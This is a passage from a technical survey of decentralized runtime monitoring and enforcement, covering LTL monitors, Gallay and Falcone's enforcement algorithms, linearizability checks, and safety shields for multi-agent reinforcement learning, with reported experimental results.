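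Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers had already found in 2014 that the number of verdicts needed to check a single state of a system depends on the condition being checked. Bonakdarpour and colleagues extended this result to LTL formulas and whole traces. They proved that for every k there is a formula with alternation number 2k that more than 2k monitors cannot check consistently with 2k or fewer verdicts. More rounds of communication do not help. They also constructed monitors that need only

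2⌈k/2⌉ + 4

verdicts for a formula with alternation number k, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. For the example, that makes eight. The additional verdicts are versions of "presumably true" and "presumably false" with different degrees of certainty.

Counting reversals shows why such degrees help. Suppose each monitor also reports the largest number of reversals its information could have produced. In the first run, M₁ reports "presumably false" with one reversal and M₂ reports "presumably true" with two. In the second run, M₂ reports the same, but M₁ reports "presumably false" with three. The verdict with the highest count is correct both times. This works in general because one of any two readings of the shared memory contains everything in the other. Additional facts never lower the count, and they raise it whenever they change the verdict. The highest count therefore always comes with the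 verdict based on the most information.

### Late verdicts and irreversible actions

A late verdict from a monitor may still be useful for raising an alarm or finding the cause, but an enforcer needs the verdict before the event takes effect. Bauer and Falcone acknowledge that their monitors usually detect violations after they have occurred. In the two-monitor example, D detects at step 2 that the deployment at step 1 was illegal. By then users have the new version, so the verdict comes too late if the deployment is irreversible.

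D could instead hold each deployment until the monitors have checked it. With n monitors, a deployment could then wait up to n steps, the bound on verdict delay. For the two Chiron specifications with poor trees, the average wait would have been more than a hundred steps. Holding deployments also works only if the rest of the system waits too. Suppose that D holds a deployment attempted at step 1, learns at step 2 that no test had failed by step 1, and releases it. If a test fails at step 2, the released deployment breaks the rule even though the check was correct. Gallay and Falcone rule this out by assuming that the system pauses after each event.

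Without a shared clock, waiting for more messages may not establish which of two events came first. If a failure and an attempted deployment are concurrent, one possible order is legal and the other is not. A sound enforcer must block the deployment, even though it may be legal. If T may have crashed, D must either hold the deployment until T answers, which may never happen, or release it without knowing whether a test has failed.

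## How do communicating enforcers correct a violation?

If an event can wait while the enforcers exchange messages, they can jointly compute which changes would make it comply, rather than only allow or block it. Some earlier decentralized enforcers did this for particular systems, such as robot swarms. Gallay and Falcone defined the problem for LTL formulas in general.

Each fact belongs to exactly one component, and only that component's enforcer can read or change it. As before, messages are reliable, enforcers are honest, and the system pauses after each global event σ. During the pause, the enforcers agree on an output event, and each changes its own facts to match it.

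Besides transparency and soundness, which here requires only that the output never be a bad prefix, Gallay and Falcone define optimality, under which the enforcers change as few facts as possible. The distance between two events is the number of facts on which they differ. Suppose the output so far is E(i) and the enforcers replace σ with σ′. The replacement is optimal if, for every event σ″,

distance(σ, σ″) < distance(σ, σ′) ⇒ E(i)·σ″ is a bad prefix.

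Optimal enforcers minimize the number of changes at each step separately, so the total over a trace may not be minimal. For example, if the formula is (p ∧ X G r) ∨ (q ∧ s) and none of the four facts ever holds in the system, optimal enforcers make p true at the first step, because that takes one change instead of two. They then have to make r true at every later step. Making q and s true at the first step would have satisfied the formula with no further changes.

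### The global algorithm

Gallay and Falcone illustrate their first algorithm with the formula ¬(G a ∨ F b), which means that a is false at some time and b is never true. Enforcer M₁ controls a, and M₂ controls b.

The enforcers first use the expansion laws to separate present from future obligations, much as in formula progression. Because they may have to replace the current event, they arrange the formula as a list of alternatives, each with a condition on that event and an obligation for the rest of the trace.

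| Alternative | Condition now | Obligation later |
|---|---|---|
| a fails now | ¬a ∧ ¬b | G ¬b |
| a fails later | ¬b | F ¬a ∧ G ¬b |

M₁ then starts a table of candidate output events, and each enforcer that receives the table does the following:

1. It splits every candidate into one version for each combination of values its own facts could take.
2. It fills these values into the conditions and adds the number of facts that differ from its observations.
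3. It deletes every alternative that has become false, and every candidate with no alternatives left.
4. It passes the table to an enforcer that controls one of the remaining facts.

Suppose the system emits {a}. M₁ observes that a holds and produces this table:

| Candidate so far | Alternatives left | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| a is false | ¬b now, then G ¬b; or ¬b now, then F ¬a ∧ G ¬b | 1 |
| a is true | ¬b now, then F ¬a ∧ G ¬b | 0 |

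M₂ splits both candidates by the value of b. The last two columns of the next table show the number of changes for the input {a} and for a second input, {a, b}. M₁'s table is the same for both inputs because M₁ does not observe b.

| Candidate | Obligation later | Changes from {a} | Changes from {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | G ¬b, or F ¬a ∧ G ¬b | 1 | 2 |
| {a} | F ¬a ∧ G ¬b | 0 | 1 |
| {b} | discarded | 2 | 1 |
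| {a, b} | discarded | 1 | 0 |

(The paper's version gives "true" instead of G ¬b in the first row, apparently a misprint, since b must never hold.)

No facts remain to fill in, so M₂ sends the finished table to M₁. Both enforcers choose the remaining candidate that requires the fewest changes to the input. They break ties by the same fixed rule, so they always choose the same event without further messages. For the input {a}, they choose {a} and change nothing. For {a, b}, the original event is no longer in the table, and {a} is the nearest remaining candidate, so M₁ leaves a unchanged and M₂ makes b false. In both cases, the formula for the next step is F ¬a ∧ G ¬b, which is equivalent to the original formula.

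If the system emits {a} forever, the enforcers never set a to false. The definition of soundness only requires that no finite output be a bad prefix, and repeating {a} never produces one.

At least one candidate always remains if the original formula is satisfiable. A satisfiable formula allows at least one first event from which the trace can still comply, and the enforcers can produce any event because every fact has an enforcer that can set it. But the enforcers also have to recognize when an obligation has become impossible to meet, as with G a ∧ F ¬a, and deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. If they use a faster simplifier that misses some contradictions, they may output a bad prefix.

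### The local algorithm

In Gallay and Falcone's second algorithm, each enforcer decides its own part of the event, then sends a single candidate to the next enforcer. It picks the candidate with the fewest changes so far and breaks ties in favor of the one with the most alternatives left. The last enforcer sends the other enforcers the formula for the next step.

The local algorithm is still sound, because every candidate it forwards has at least one alternative that the remaining enforcers can satisfy. It is also transparent, because if the original event complies, its candidate remains in every round and is the only one with no changes. But the algorithm is not optimal, because an early choice can force many later ones.

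The paper's example is a crossroads with four traffic lights, each with its own enforcer. Exactly one opposite pair, lights 1 and 3 or lights 2 and 4, must be green. If lights 1, 2 and 3 are green, M₁ and M₃ leave theirs unchanged and M₂ turns light 2 off, which is the best correction. Now suppose that lights 1, 2 and 4 are green. Turning off light 1 would be enough, but the local algorithm proceeds as follows:

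| Enforcer | Light on arrival | What the rule still allows | Decision | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | green | either pair | leave it green | 0 |
| M₂ | green | light 3 green, 2 and 4 off | turn it off | 1 |
| M₃ | off | light 3 green, 4 off | turn it green | 2 |
| M₄ | green | light 4 off | turn it off | 3 |

M₁ keeps its light green because this requires no change, but that commits the others to the wrong pair. If M₂ had gone first, it would have kept light 2 green, and only M₁ would have made a change.

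### Messages, memory and quality of corrections

With n enforcers, both algorithms need at most n − 1 messages to visit every enforcer and another n − 1 to announce the result. A central enforcer at one of the components would need as many messages to collect every observation and reply. The decentralized algorithms need fewer messages when the formula does not depend on some components' current facts, because the table can skip those components.

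The two algorithms differ mainly in the size of their messages. In the global algorithm, the number of candidates can double with every fact. If the rule is that at least one of twenty components must always be running, no enforcer before the last can rule out any candidate, so the table has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 candidates after nineteen enforcers. The local algorithm passes on a single candidate and does just as well here. If no component is running, the first nineteen enforcers change nothing and the last one starts its component.

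However, many rules keep the global table small. In the crossroads example, four facts could give sixteen candidates, but at most two remain after each round, one for each pair of lights.

Both algorithms must also rearrange the formula into alternatives, which can take time exponential in the formula's size. Gallay and Falcone bound the computing time for each event by the total time for this rearrangement, one table update per enforcer and the final decision. For the local algorithm, the bound includes one decision per enforcer instead of the single final decision. It leaves out the time messages spend in transit. The enforcers update the table one after another, so a long chain of them can be much slower than a central enforcer that receives all its reports at once.

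*DECENT*, a later benchmark, compares both algorithms with a central enforcer. One experiment used random formulas, traces of 100 random events, and three components with two facts each. The decentralized algorithms sent fewer messages than the central enforcer, but their messages were much larger because they contained candidates and partly evaluated formulas. The local algorithm sent messages two to four times smaller than the global algorithm's and, for the largest formulas, needed almost three times less memory.

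The local algorithm's corrections were also nearly as good as the global algorithm's. Their outputs differed in about one event per trace, and both made almost the same number of changes on average. For one group of formulas based on common specification patterns, the outputs differed in about four events per trace.

These results come from traces generated in advance, so the system never reacted to a correction, and the benchmark did not measure delays. Some random formulas with many nested "until" and "always" operators kept growing from step to step, which was one reason for keeping the traces short.

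### What fails without each assumption

Because the enforcers can change any fact, they can make a correction at every step, but the one with the fewest changes may not be the one a designer wants. Suppose a failed test and a deployment occur in the same step, which the rule G(fail → G ¬deploy) forbids. Removing either fact takes one change and satisfies the rule. If D removes the deployment, the faulty version doesn't reach users, but if T removes the failure, it still does.

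The two corrections are equally close, so the global algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. In the local algorithm, the choice depends on the order in which the enforcers act. If T goes first, it keeps the failure and D then has to block the deployment. If D goes first, it keeps the deployment and T erases the failure.

A designer can prevent this by forbidding T to change test results. The global algorithm then finds the right correction, but the local one gets stuck if D goes first. D still keeps the deployment, since there might have been no failure, and T then has no permitted candidate. T therefore has to go first. If the rule is reversed, so that no test may fail after a deployment, the same restriction on T can leave even the global table empty.

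Without reliable messages, the enforcers may wait forever for a lost table, which is safe but stops the whole system. Giving up after a time limit can be worse, because the violation can remain. In the crossroads example with lights 1, 2 and 4 green, the global algorithm would turn off light 1. If M₁ misses the final message and leaves its light unchanged, all three lights stay green. A crashed enforcer causes the same problems.

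The guarantee fails if an enforcer sends false information. For example, M₁ can report that it has turned off light 1 but leave it on, and the other enforcers cannot check because they do not observe that light.

The pause after each event matters because the formula for the next event depends on how the enforcers corrected the last one. If the system does not wait, the enforcers can queue the new event until they have that formula, but the system may have produced that event in response to something the enforcers have since changed. If the components do not share time steps, the enforcers have no single global event to correct.

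### Blocking message sequences without a shared clock

*Decentralized Runtime Enforcement of Message Sequences in Message-Based Systems* (Samadi, Ghassemi and Khosravi, 2020) describes enforcers that work without a shared clock or a pause after every event. They prevent a forbidden sequence of messages by blocking its last message. In one example, a visitor to a building may enter a restricted area, E, only from A through C. Opening the doors to A, B and E in that order is therefore forbidden. If the visitor goes from B to D, however, the path leads back to A, which cancels the partial sequence, so the route A, B, D, C, E is legal.

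An automaton describes the forbidden message sequences. Some of its transitions extend a sequence, and others cancel it. Each enforcer stores only the transitions for messages its own process sends, the transitions that could come just before those, and the transitions that cancel these earlier ones. A message from the middle of a sequence goes out immediately. The enforcer then queries the relevant neighbors to check whether the sequence had already reached that point, and records the result. A process has to wait for the answer only when it is about to send the last message of a sequence.

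If *fail, deploy* is the forbidden sequence, D cannot prevent a violation just by waiting for T's answer, because a test can still fail after T answers and before D releases the deployment. Samadi and colleagues prevent this by making T, once it has answered no, hold back any failure until D reports that it has dealt with the deployment. This works for messages that an enforcer can delay, but in the original deployment system T cannot delay test results, so the race remains.

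The enforcers use vector clocks to determine the order of messages. When two messages are concurrent, an enforcer assumes they occurred in the forbidden order, so it may block a message that would not have completed a forbidden sequence. Enforcers can avoid some of these unnecessary blocks by requesting information at the right time. Suppose a deployment happens before a test fails, with no messages between the agents. If T reports the failure when it occurs, D cannot determine which event came first. If D queries T after the deployment and T replies that no test has failed yet, D can determine that the deployment came first.

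The method can also deadlock. If the sequences m₁m₂ and m₂m₁ are both forbidden and two processes are about to send m₁ and m₂, each may wait for the other forever. Samadi and colleagues left detecting such deadlocks to future work. Their algorithm is also no longer sound if an enforcer fails or a process hides its messages.

In simulations with three to twelve processes and forbidden sequences of six to ten messages, the number of extra messages and the time processes spent blocked grew about linearly with the complexity of the application. But each message in a forbidden sequence could occur at most twice, so the simulations do not show how the method performs in long runs where messages repeat often.

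### Enforcing linearizability

Researchers have also studied what enforcers can do when no process ever has to wait for another and any process may crash. Their main example is linearizability, a standard correctness condition for data that several processes use at once. A run is linearizable if its operations could have produced the same results when performed one at a time, in an order that keeps operation A before operation B whenever A finished before B began.

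Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) show why this is hard to check without waiting. Suppose a shared register contains 0, process P writes 1 to it, and process Q reads it. Each process can run checking code before and after its operation, but cannot see inside the register's implementation.

| Step | Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q announce their operations | P and Q announce their operations |
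| 2 | P writes 1 | Q reads 1 |
| 3 | Q reads 1 | P writes 1 |
| 4 | P and Q record their results | P and Q record their results |

In the faulty run, the register returns a value that nobody has written yet. The checking code runs only at steps 1 and 4, so it produces the same records in both runs, and no checker can classify both correctly. If Q could not start until P had recorded its result, this particular confusion could not arise.

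In 2023, Castañeda and Rodríguez found a way around the problem that also enforces linearizability. They wrap the register in a new object whose operations include the announcement and the record. In both runs, the wrapped operations overlap, so a user of the new object may treat the write as having come first. The faulty run is therefore linearizable to the user. Before returning a result, each process checks whether the records so far allow some correct order, and returns an error if they do not. Even if the original implementation is faulty, users never receive a result that breaks linearizability, though they may receive errors instead.

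This guarantee covers only the wrapped object, so faults in the original can remain hidden, as in the example. Each operation also takes longer, because the process has to read the others' records. The 2023 method did this with snapshots, which capture all the records at one moment. Snapshots can be slow unless they use a complicated algorithm. *Towards Efficient Runtime Verified Linearizable Algorithms* (Rodríguez and Castañeda, 2024) replaced them with a simpler operation, called a collect, that reads the records one after another.

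*On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) traces the underlying difficulty to where the checking code runs. It examines when this code can detect that one operation finished before another began.

| Where the code records an operation | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start and after the end | Every order it reports is real | It can miss a real order |
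| Just after the start and just before the end | It reports every real order | It can report an order between overlapping operations |

No placement of the code avoids both false alarms and missed faults, even if the code can use arbitrarily powerful shared objects and has a perfect record of the order of its own steps. The 2023 wrapper records operations from outside the implementation, so it never reports a fault in a correct implementation but can miss a real one.

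Rodríguez and colleagues also compared three ways to produce time stamps: a central counter, a counter split into several parts, and a collect. When the code is outside the operations, all three ensure that every reported order is real, so a designer can choose among them by speed. On a 64-core machine, the split counter was about 1.2 times as fast as the collect and avoided the congestion of a central counter.

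The same choice arises for the deployment rule if tests and deployments take time. Suppose the rule forbids starting a deployment after a failed test has finished. Enforcers that record events from outside may miss that order and allow an illegal deployment. Recording events from inside avoids this, but the enforcers may then stop a deployment that began before the test finished, and they must be able to abort a deployment that has already started.

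## What does it cost to make each local rule safe on its own?

A designer can give each enforcer a local rule strict enough that all the local rules together imply the global one. Each enforcer can then apply its rule without information about the other components, so the enforcers need no messages and no event has to wait for an answer. However, they block some behaviour that the global rule allows.

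Let K be the set of legal global traces, as before, and let Rᵢ be the set of local traces that enforcer i permits. The local rules are sound if

P₁⁻¹(R₁) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ⁻¹(Rₙ) ⊆ K.

The left side contains the global traces in which every local trace complies with its own rule. The enforcers block any trace in K that is missing from the left side, even though it is compliant. They can avoid this loss entirely only if K is controllable and co-observable.

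Each enforcer must also be able to uphold its own rule. In the original deployment system, T could not uphold "no test ever fails", so the only rule left is "nobody ever deploys".

### Splitting a spending cap

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100, and each has an enforcer that can monitor and block only that agent's payments. If each enforcer caps its agent's spending at 50, the total cannot exceed 100. The table compares this split with an uneven one.

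| Agent 1 spends | Agent 2 spends | Shared cap of 100 | Split 50 and 50 | Split 70 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 70 | 20 | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| 20 | 70 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 70 | 40 | forbidden | blocked | blocked |

Every split that adds up to 100 is sound, and raising either limit would make it unsound. No split allows everything another allows, because each allows some pair of totals that the others block. In whole amounts, 5,151 pairs comply with the shared cap, and the equal split allows 51 × 51 = 2,601 of them, more than any other split. With ten agents and a limit of 10 each, the enforcers allow only about one in 1,800 of the compliant combinations. How much this matters depends on which combinations the agents attempt. If they all spend similar amounts, an equal split blocks little.

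A few messages can recover much of the loss. If agent 1 needs 70 and agent 2 has spent only 20, enforcer 2 can lower its own limit to 30 and then send enforcer 1 a message to raise its limit to 70. The two limits never add up to more than 100, even if the message arrives late or not at all. A lost message therefore blocks some payments but, unlike a lost report of a failed test, never causes a violation.

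### Two robots at a crossing

Suppose two robots reach a crossing at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. There are several ways to turn this constraint into local rules.

| Local rule | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit an action if some choice by the other robot makes it safe | go or wait | go or wait | they can collide |
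| Permit an action only if every choice by the other robot leaves it safe | wait | wait | neither ever crosses |
| Robot 1 has right of way | go or wait | wait | sound, but robot 2 never crosses |
| Robot 2 has right of way | wait | go or wait | sound, but robot 1 never crosses |

If the robots choose independently, any action one may take can occur together with any action the other may take, so the permitted joint actions always form a product, {robot 1's actions} × {robot 2's actions}. The three safe joint actions do not form a product, and the largest products that fit inside them are the two right-of-way rules. Neither rule is more permissive than the other, and adding any action to either one would permit a collision.

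A central enforcer does not face this choice. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) cites the standard result that a central shield for a safety property has a unique most permissive version, which permits every action that at least one sound shield permits. But combining the two right-of-way rules in this way would let both robots go. The paper shows that the first rule in the table is unsound, using an example with the same structure in which two agents each control one bit and only (1, 1) is unsafe.

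The robots' difficulty is that neither can see the other's choice before making its own, even if both can see the whole crossing and know everything that has happened there. A signal visible to both would help, such as a traffic light that gives robot 1 right of way on green and robot 2 on red. Each rule would still be a product at any given moment, but both robots would get across.

### Protocols that divide without loss

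Designers who are free to choose how the components communicate can sometimes avoid the loss. Multiparty session types, a method from programming language theory, start from a global description of who sends which message to whom and in what order. Projecting this description onto one participant gives a local protocol that covers only the messages that participant sends or receives. If the projection succeeds for every participant and they all follow their local protocols, together they follow the global description and do not get stuck.

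Suppose the tester sends the deployer either *pass* or *fail*, and the deployer releases the version only after *pass*. This protocol can be split into one part for each participant. Suppose a third participant should then announce the release after a pass and do nothing after a failure. If neither of the others sends the announcer a message, the projection fails because the announcer cannot tell whether the version passed. Adding a message from the deployer to the announcer fixes the protocol. The method avoids blocking compliant behaviour by requiring the designer to include every message that a participant needs.

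### Shields for several learning agents

Much of the recent work on sound local rules comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The agent's policy determines which action it chooses in each situation. An untrained agent tries dangerous actions along with useful ones, so its shield has to work during and after training.

Penalizing unsafe actions is not an adequate substitute for enforcement. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained pairs of agents to cross four grid maps and gave them a negative reward for collisions. Increasing the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions for agents that learned independently. On two of the maps, these agents learned to avoid the penalty by not going to their destinations.

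A central shield can rule out collisions. The usual method treats safety as a game between the agents and their environment. It starts with the set of all states that comply with the rule, deletes every state where no joint action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set, and repeats until nothing changes. The shield then permits only joint actions that keep the system in the set. This also excludes actions that are harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable, such as accelerating when there will be no room to brake.

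The computation needed to construct a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not construct one for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore developed factored shields, each of which covers one region. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides permit it. If either shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, which the shield for its current region already accounts for.

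In two tasks with four agents each, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and about 14,419 times in the other, although in the second they also earned more reward than with shields. On the four two-agent maps, both central and factored shields prevented all collisions, but agents needed slightly more steps with factored shields. On the SUNY map, for example, they averaged 14.0 steps, compared with 12.0 under a central shield.

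Factored shields still need to coordinate at borders, and agents can get stuck there. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes shields that merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart. A merged shield can allow a move that two separate shields would block for lack of information. But if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield again, with the same computational problem.

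### Enlarging local permissions one action at a time

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into local ones that need no communication. The method requires all agents to observe the same label, which describes the part of the situation that matters for safety, such as the agents' relative positions.

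The local shields have to meet two conditions. Every combination of locally permitted actions must be safe, and each local shield must be able to work out the central shield's next state without knowing what the other agents did. For each shield state and label, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks one safe joint action and permits each agent only its own part of it.
2. It considers one further action for one agent and combines it with everything the other agents may already do.
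3. It permits the action if all these combinations are safe and the next label will still identify the next shield state, whichever permitted joint action the agents take.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining actions and agents.

At the crossing, the algorithm could start with both robots waiting.

| Action considered | New joint actions (robot 1, robot 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | (go, wait) | permit |
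| Robot 2 goes | (wait, go), (go, go) | reject, because (go, go) is unsafe |

The algorithm gives right of way to whichever robot it considers first, in this case robot 1. It always finds a sound answer because a single safe joint action is enough, but its arbitrary choices can affect how much the agents can achieve later.

The condition on shield states can exclude safe actions. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a valve and can see whether water flows through the other valves, but not whether those valves are open. Sometimes no water flows through an open valve, so if the shield must remember whether a valve was open, a step without flow leaves the other agents unsure of the shield's state. An algorithm that has already permitted "keep it closed" would then reject "open it", since the next label might not show which of the two happened.

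If the central shield already meets both conditions, the local shields permit everything it does. Otherwise, they may permit less, and the algorithm does not guarantee the best possible division. Melcer and colleagues measured the loss for two robots with five actions each on the four grid maps. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the local shields 22.07. The restrictions mostly applied when the robots were close together, so the average over all shield states understates the loss at a busy crossing.

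Constructing the central shield took about five minutes, and dividing it took less than 30 seconds. The division takes time proportional to the number of pairs of shield states and labels, but the number of states in a central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. For the grid maps, the first shield that the synthesis tool produced had 71,130 states, many of them redundant.

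In tests after training, neither kind of shield allowed any violations. Rewards were usually similar, though local shields sometimes earned less, such as 80.3 against 88.4 on the Pentagon map with random starting positions. In a second task, two particles with momentum had to pass each other without colliding or drifting too far apart. The results below are for agents that started at random positions and could see positions but not speeds.

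| Shield | Average return | Violations in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 70.8 | 0 |
| Local | 80.5 | 0 |
| None | 33.2 | 115.7 |

The shields could infer speed from successive positions, but the agents' policies could not. It is less obvious why local shields should lead to higher returns than a more permissive central one. In a later paper, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield may permit an agent's action at one time and forbid it at another for reasons the agent cannot observe. To a learning agent, the environment then seems to keep changing.

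### Agents with different observations

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to agents with different observations, such as two robots on opposite sides of a wall. A first version of the algorithm chooses a set of allowed actions for each agent in every state, so that any combination of those actions is safe. After an observation, each agent may take only the actions that its shield permits in every state that could have produced that observation.

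Making each local rule safe on its own can leave an agent with no allowed action. In the paper's example, two agents must choose the same action in state s₀ and opposite actions in state s₁. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

| Choice of products | Agent 1 in s₀ | Agent 1 in s₁ | Agent 2 in s₀ | Agent 2 in s₁ | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always does the same | a₀ | a₀ | a₀ | a₁ | no |
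| Agent 2 always does the same | a₀ | a₁ | a₀ | a₀ | yes |

Both choices are safe in each state on its own, but the first requires agent 2 to distinguish states that look the same to it. The products for different states therefore can't be chosen independently, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

Melcer and colleagues hand this search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The conditions are:

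- The algorithm selects exactly one safe product for each state.
- If the product for a state excludes an action for some agent, that agent may not take the action after any observation it could make in that state.
- Every agent has at least one permitted action after every observation.

Any solution gives sound local shields. The algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes fails even when suitable shields exist. This is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable.

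The flashlight task shows how large a problem missing information can be. Two agents on a grid can see only adjacent squares and must move at every step. Turning on a flashlight lets them see each other within five squares for one step, after which it has to recharge. The SAT-based version of the new method could find local shields for this task, but the simpler version and the 2022 method could not. Melcer and colleagues tested the SAT-based version with and without one step of memory. The table gives average returns, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets for unshielded agents; the shielded agents had none.

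| Grid | Recharge steps | Local, no memory | Local, one step of memory | Central | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

Without memory, a shield has to allow for the other agent being anywhere out of sight after every dark step. One step of memory lets the agents use what they have just seen, so they can move more freely for a short time after the light goes out. On the small grid, the local shields still reduced reward a great deal when the flashlight was slow to recharge. On the large grid, local shields with memory had higher average returns than the central one, but the averages are from ten training runs and the central shield's results varied widely.

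Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give local shields a longer memory by letting the designer write down a global plan. The plan can require the next state to lie in a given set, choose between branches according to the current state, and repeat. A program then converts it into local shields in three stages:

1. It turns the plan into an automaton that tracks which part of the plan comes next.
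2. It builds a global shield that also tracks which states the system could be in, and selects a largest safe product of local actions at each step.
3. It gives each agent a local shield that tracks every state of the global shield consistent with the agent's observations. The local shield permits the actions that are allowed in all of them.

In the paper's simplest example, two agents see nothing. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory cannot determine when one should let the other pass. The plan lists three successive safe positions that lead both agents to their targets, and each local shield can follow it by tracking the current step. A model checker, which examines all possible behaviour of a model, confirmed that the agents could not collide and that the shields would always allow at least one action.

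Yang and Yoshida also tested two more general plans on random grids. The cautious plan only requires the next state to be safe. The flexible plan has a separate branch for every combination of observations, so it can allow an action in one situation even if that action would be unsafe in another. The agents chose at random among their permitted actions. A "shield failure" means a local shield could not offer any action as safe.

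| Agents on a 4 × 4 grid | Distance they can see | Plan | Collisions | Shield failures | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | no shield | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | flexible | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | no shield | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
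| 3 | 2 | flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both plans prevented collisions in every configuration, so they can't be told apart by counting collisions alone. The cautious plan was safe mainly because it often kept agents where they were. The flexible plan was far more useful, but when the agents saw too little, its shields often had no safe action to offer. A robot that must act at every step cannot rely on such a shield.

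In a separate test, two agents on a 3 × 3 grid learned policies with and without shields. The shielded agents never collided, while the unshielded agents collided less often as training continued but never stopped. Shielded agents with the flexible plan reached their targets most often, whether they had trained with the shield or received it afterwards. Trained agents with the cautious plan did little better than random ones.

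### Relying on the other shields

The methods described so far derive local rules from a central shield or a global plan. Brorholt and colleagues avoid constructing a central shield by designing each local shield on the assumption that certain others work correctly. Their main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it. Both cars would then stop, and the middle car could no longer control its distance from the car ahead.

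The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe distance without any assumptions. The next car's shield can then assume that the rear car will not hit it, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees from shields earlier in this order, so the argument is not circular.

For three cars with a maximum distance of 50 metres, Brorholt and colleagues computed a central shield in 78 minutes and the local shields in 3 seconds. With the original limit of 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, while a local shield took 6.5 seconds and could be reused for every controlled car in a line of ten.

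They then trained the cars one after another, assigning lower costs to shorter distances. The shielded cars reached an average cost of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded policy reached 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. The difference between the trained shielded cars and the unshielded ones therefore includes the added cost of driving safely as well as any effect of the training method.

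The same approach worked for a network of ten chemical production units, which had to avoid overflowing and keep two consumers supplied. One unit could guarantee its supply only if the units upstream did not run dry. The designer must find and specify such guarantees by hand, and their dependencies must not form a loop. Once the guarantees were specified, computing the local shields took less than a second.

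### Contracts in which agents depend on each other

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the requirement for an order. A contract gives each agent an obligation, written as an LTL safety formula, and each agent may rely on all the other agents' obligations. The algorithm checks the whole contract at once:

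1. It checks that the obligations together imply the global rule.
2. It builds an automaton for each obligation and combines these automata with a model of the environment.
3. It deletes every combined state in which an agent has broken its obligation.
4. It deletes every state in which it cannot give each agent at least one action so that all combinations of permitted actions lead to remaining states, whatever the environment does. It repeats this step until nothing changes.
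5. It accepts the contract if the initial state remains. In each remaining state, the local shields permit one of the products found in step 4.

The shields can safely rely on each other here because the proof proceeds one step at a time. All obligations hold at the start. If they hold at one step, every permitted combination of actions keeps the system in a remaining state, so they also hold at the next step. No agent relies on an obligation that other shields will uphold only if that agent acts safely in the future.

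In the Pressure Plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. Without a contract, the holders might leave at any time, so a local shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways altogether. Under the contract, each holder must stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can safely go through.

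Contracts do not remove the restriction to products. At the crossing, a contract under which robot 2 always waits lets robot 1 go, but it still blocks the equally safe alternative. The improvement is that reward can determine which safe behaviour to keep. Before training, the algorithm searches for contracts that pass the check and puts them in a library. During training, it tries one contract for several episodes, records the average reward, and then selects the next contract C with the highest score

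μ(C) + β√(log(1 + N)/N(C)).

Here μ(C) is the average reward under C, N(C) is the number of times the algorithm has tried C, and N is the total number of trials. Older trials count for less because the agents' policies keep changing. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and β sets how strongly. Agents switch contracts only between episodes, and every contract in the library is sound, so trying different contracts cannot break the global rule.

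Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The table includes training times for agents that learned independently under contracts and for a single shielded controller that chose all the actions.

| Environment | Global rule | Possible with ordinary local shields? | Contracts accepted | Hours with contracts | Hours with one controller |
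|---|---|---|---|---|---|
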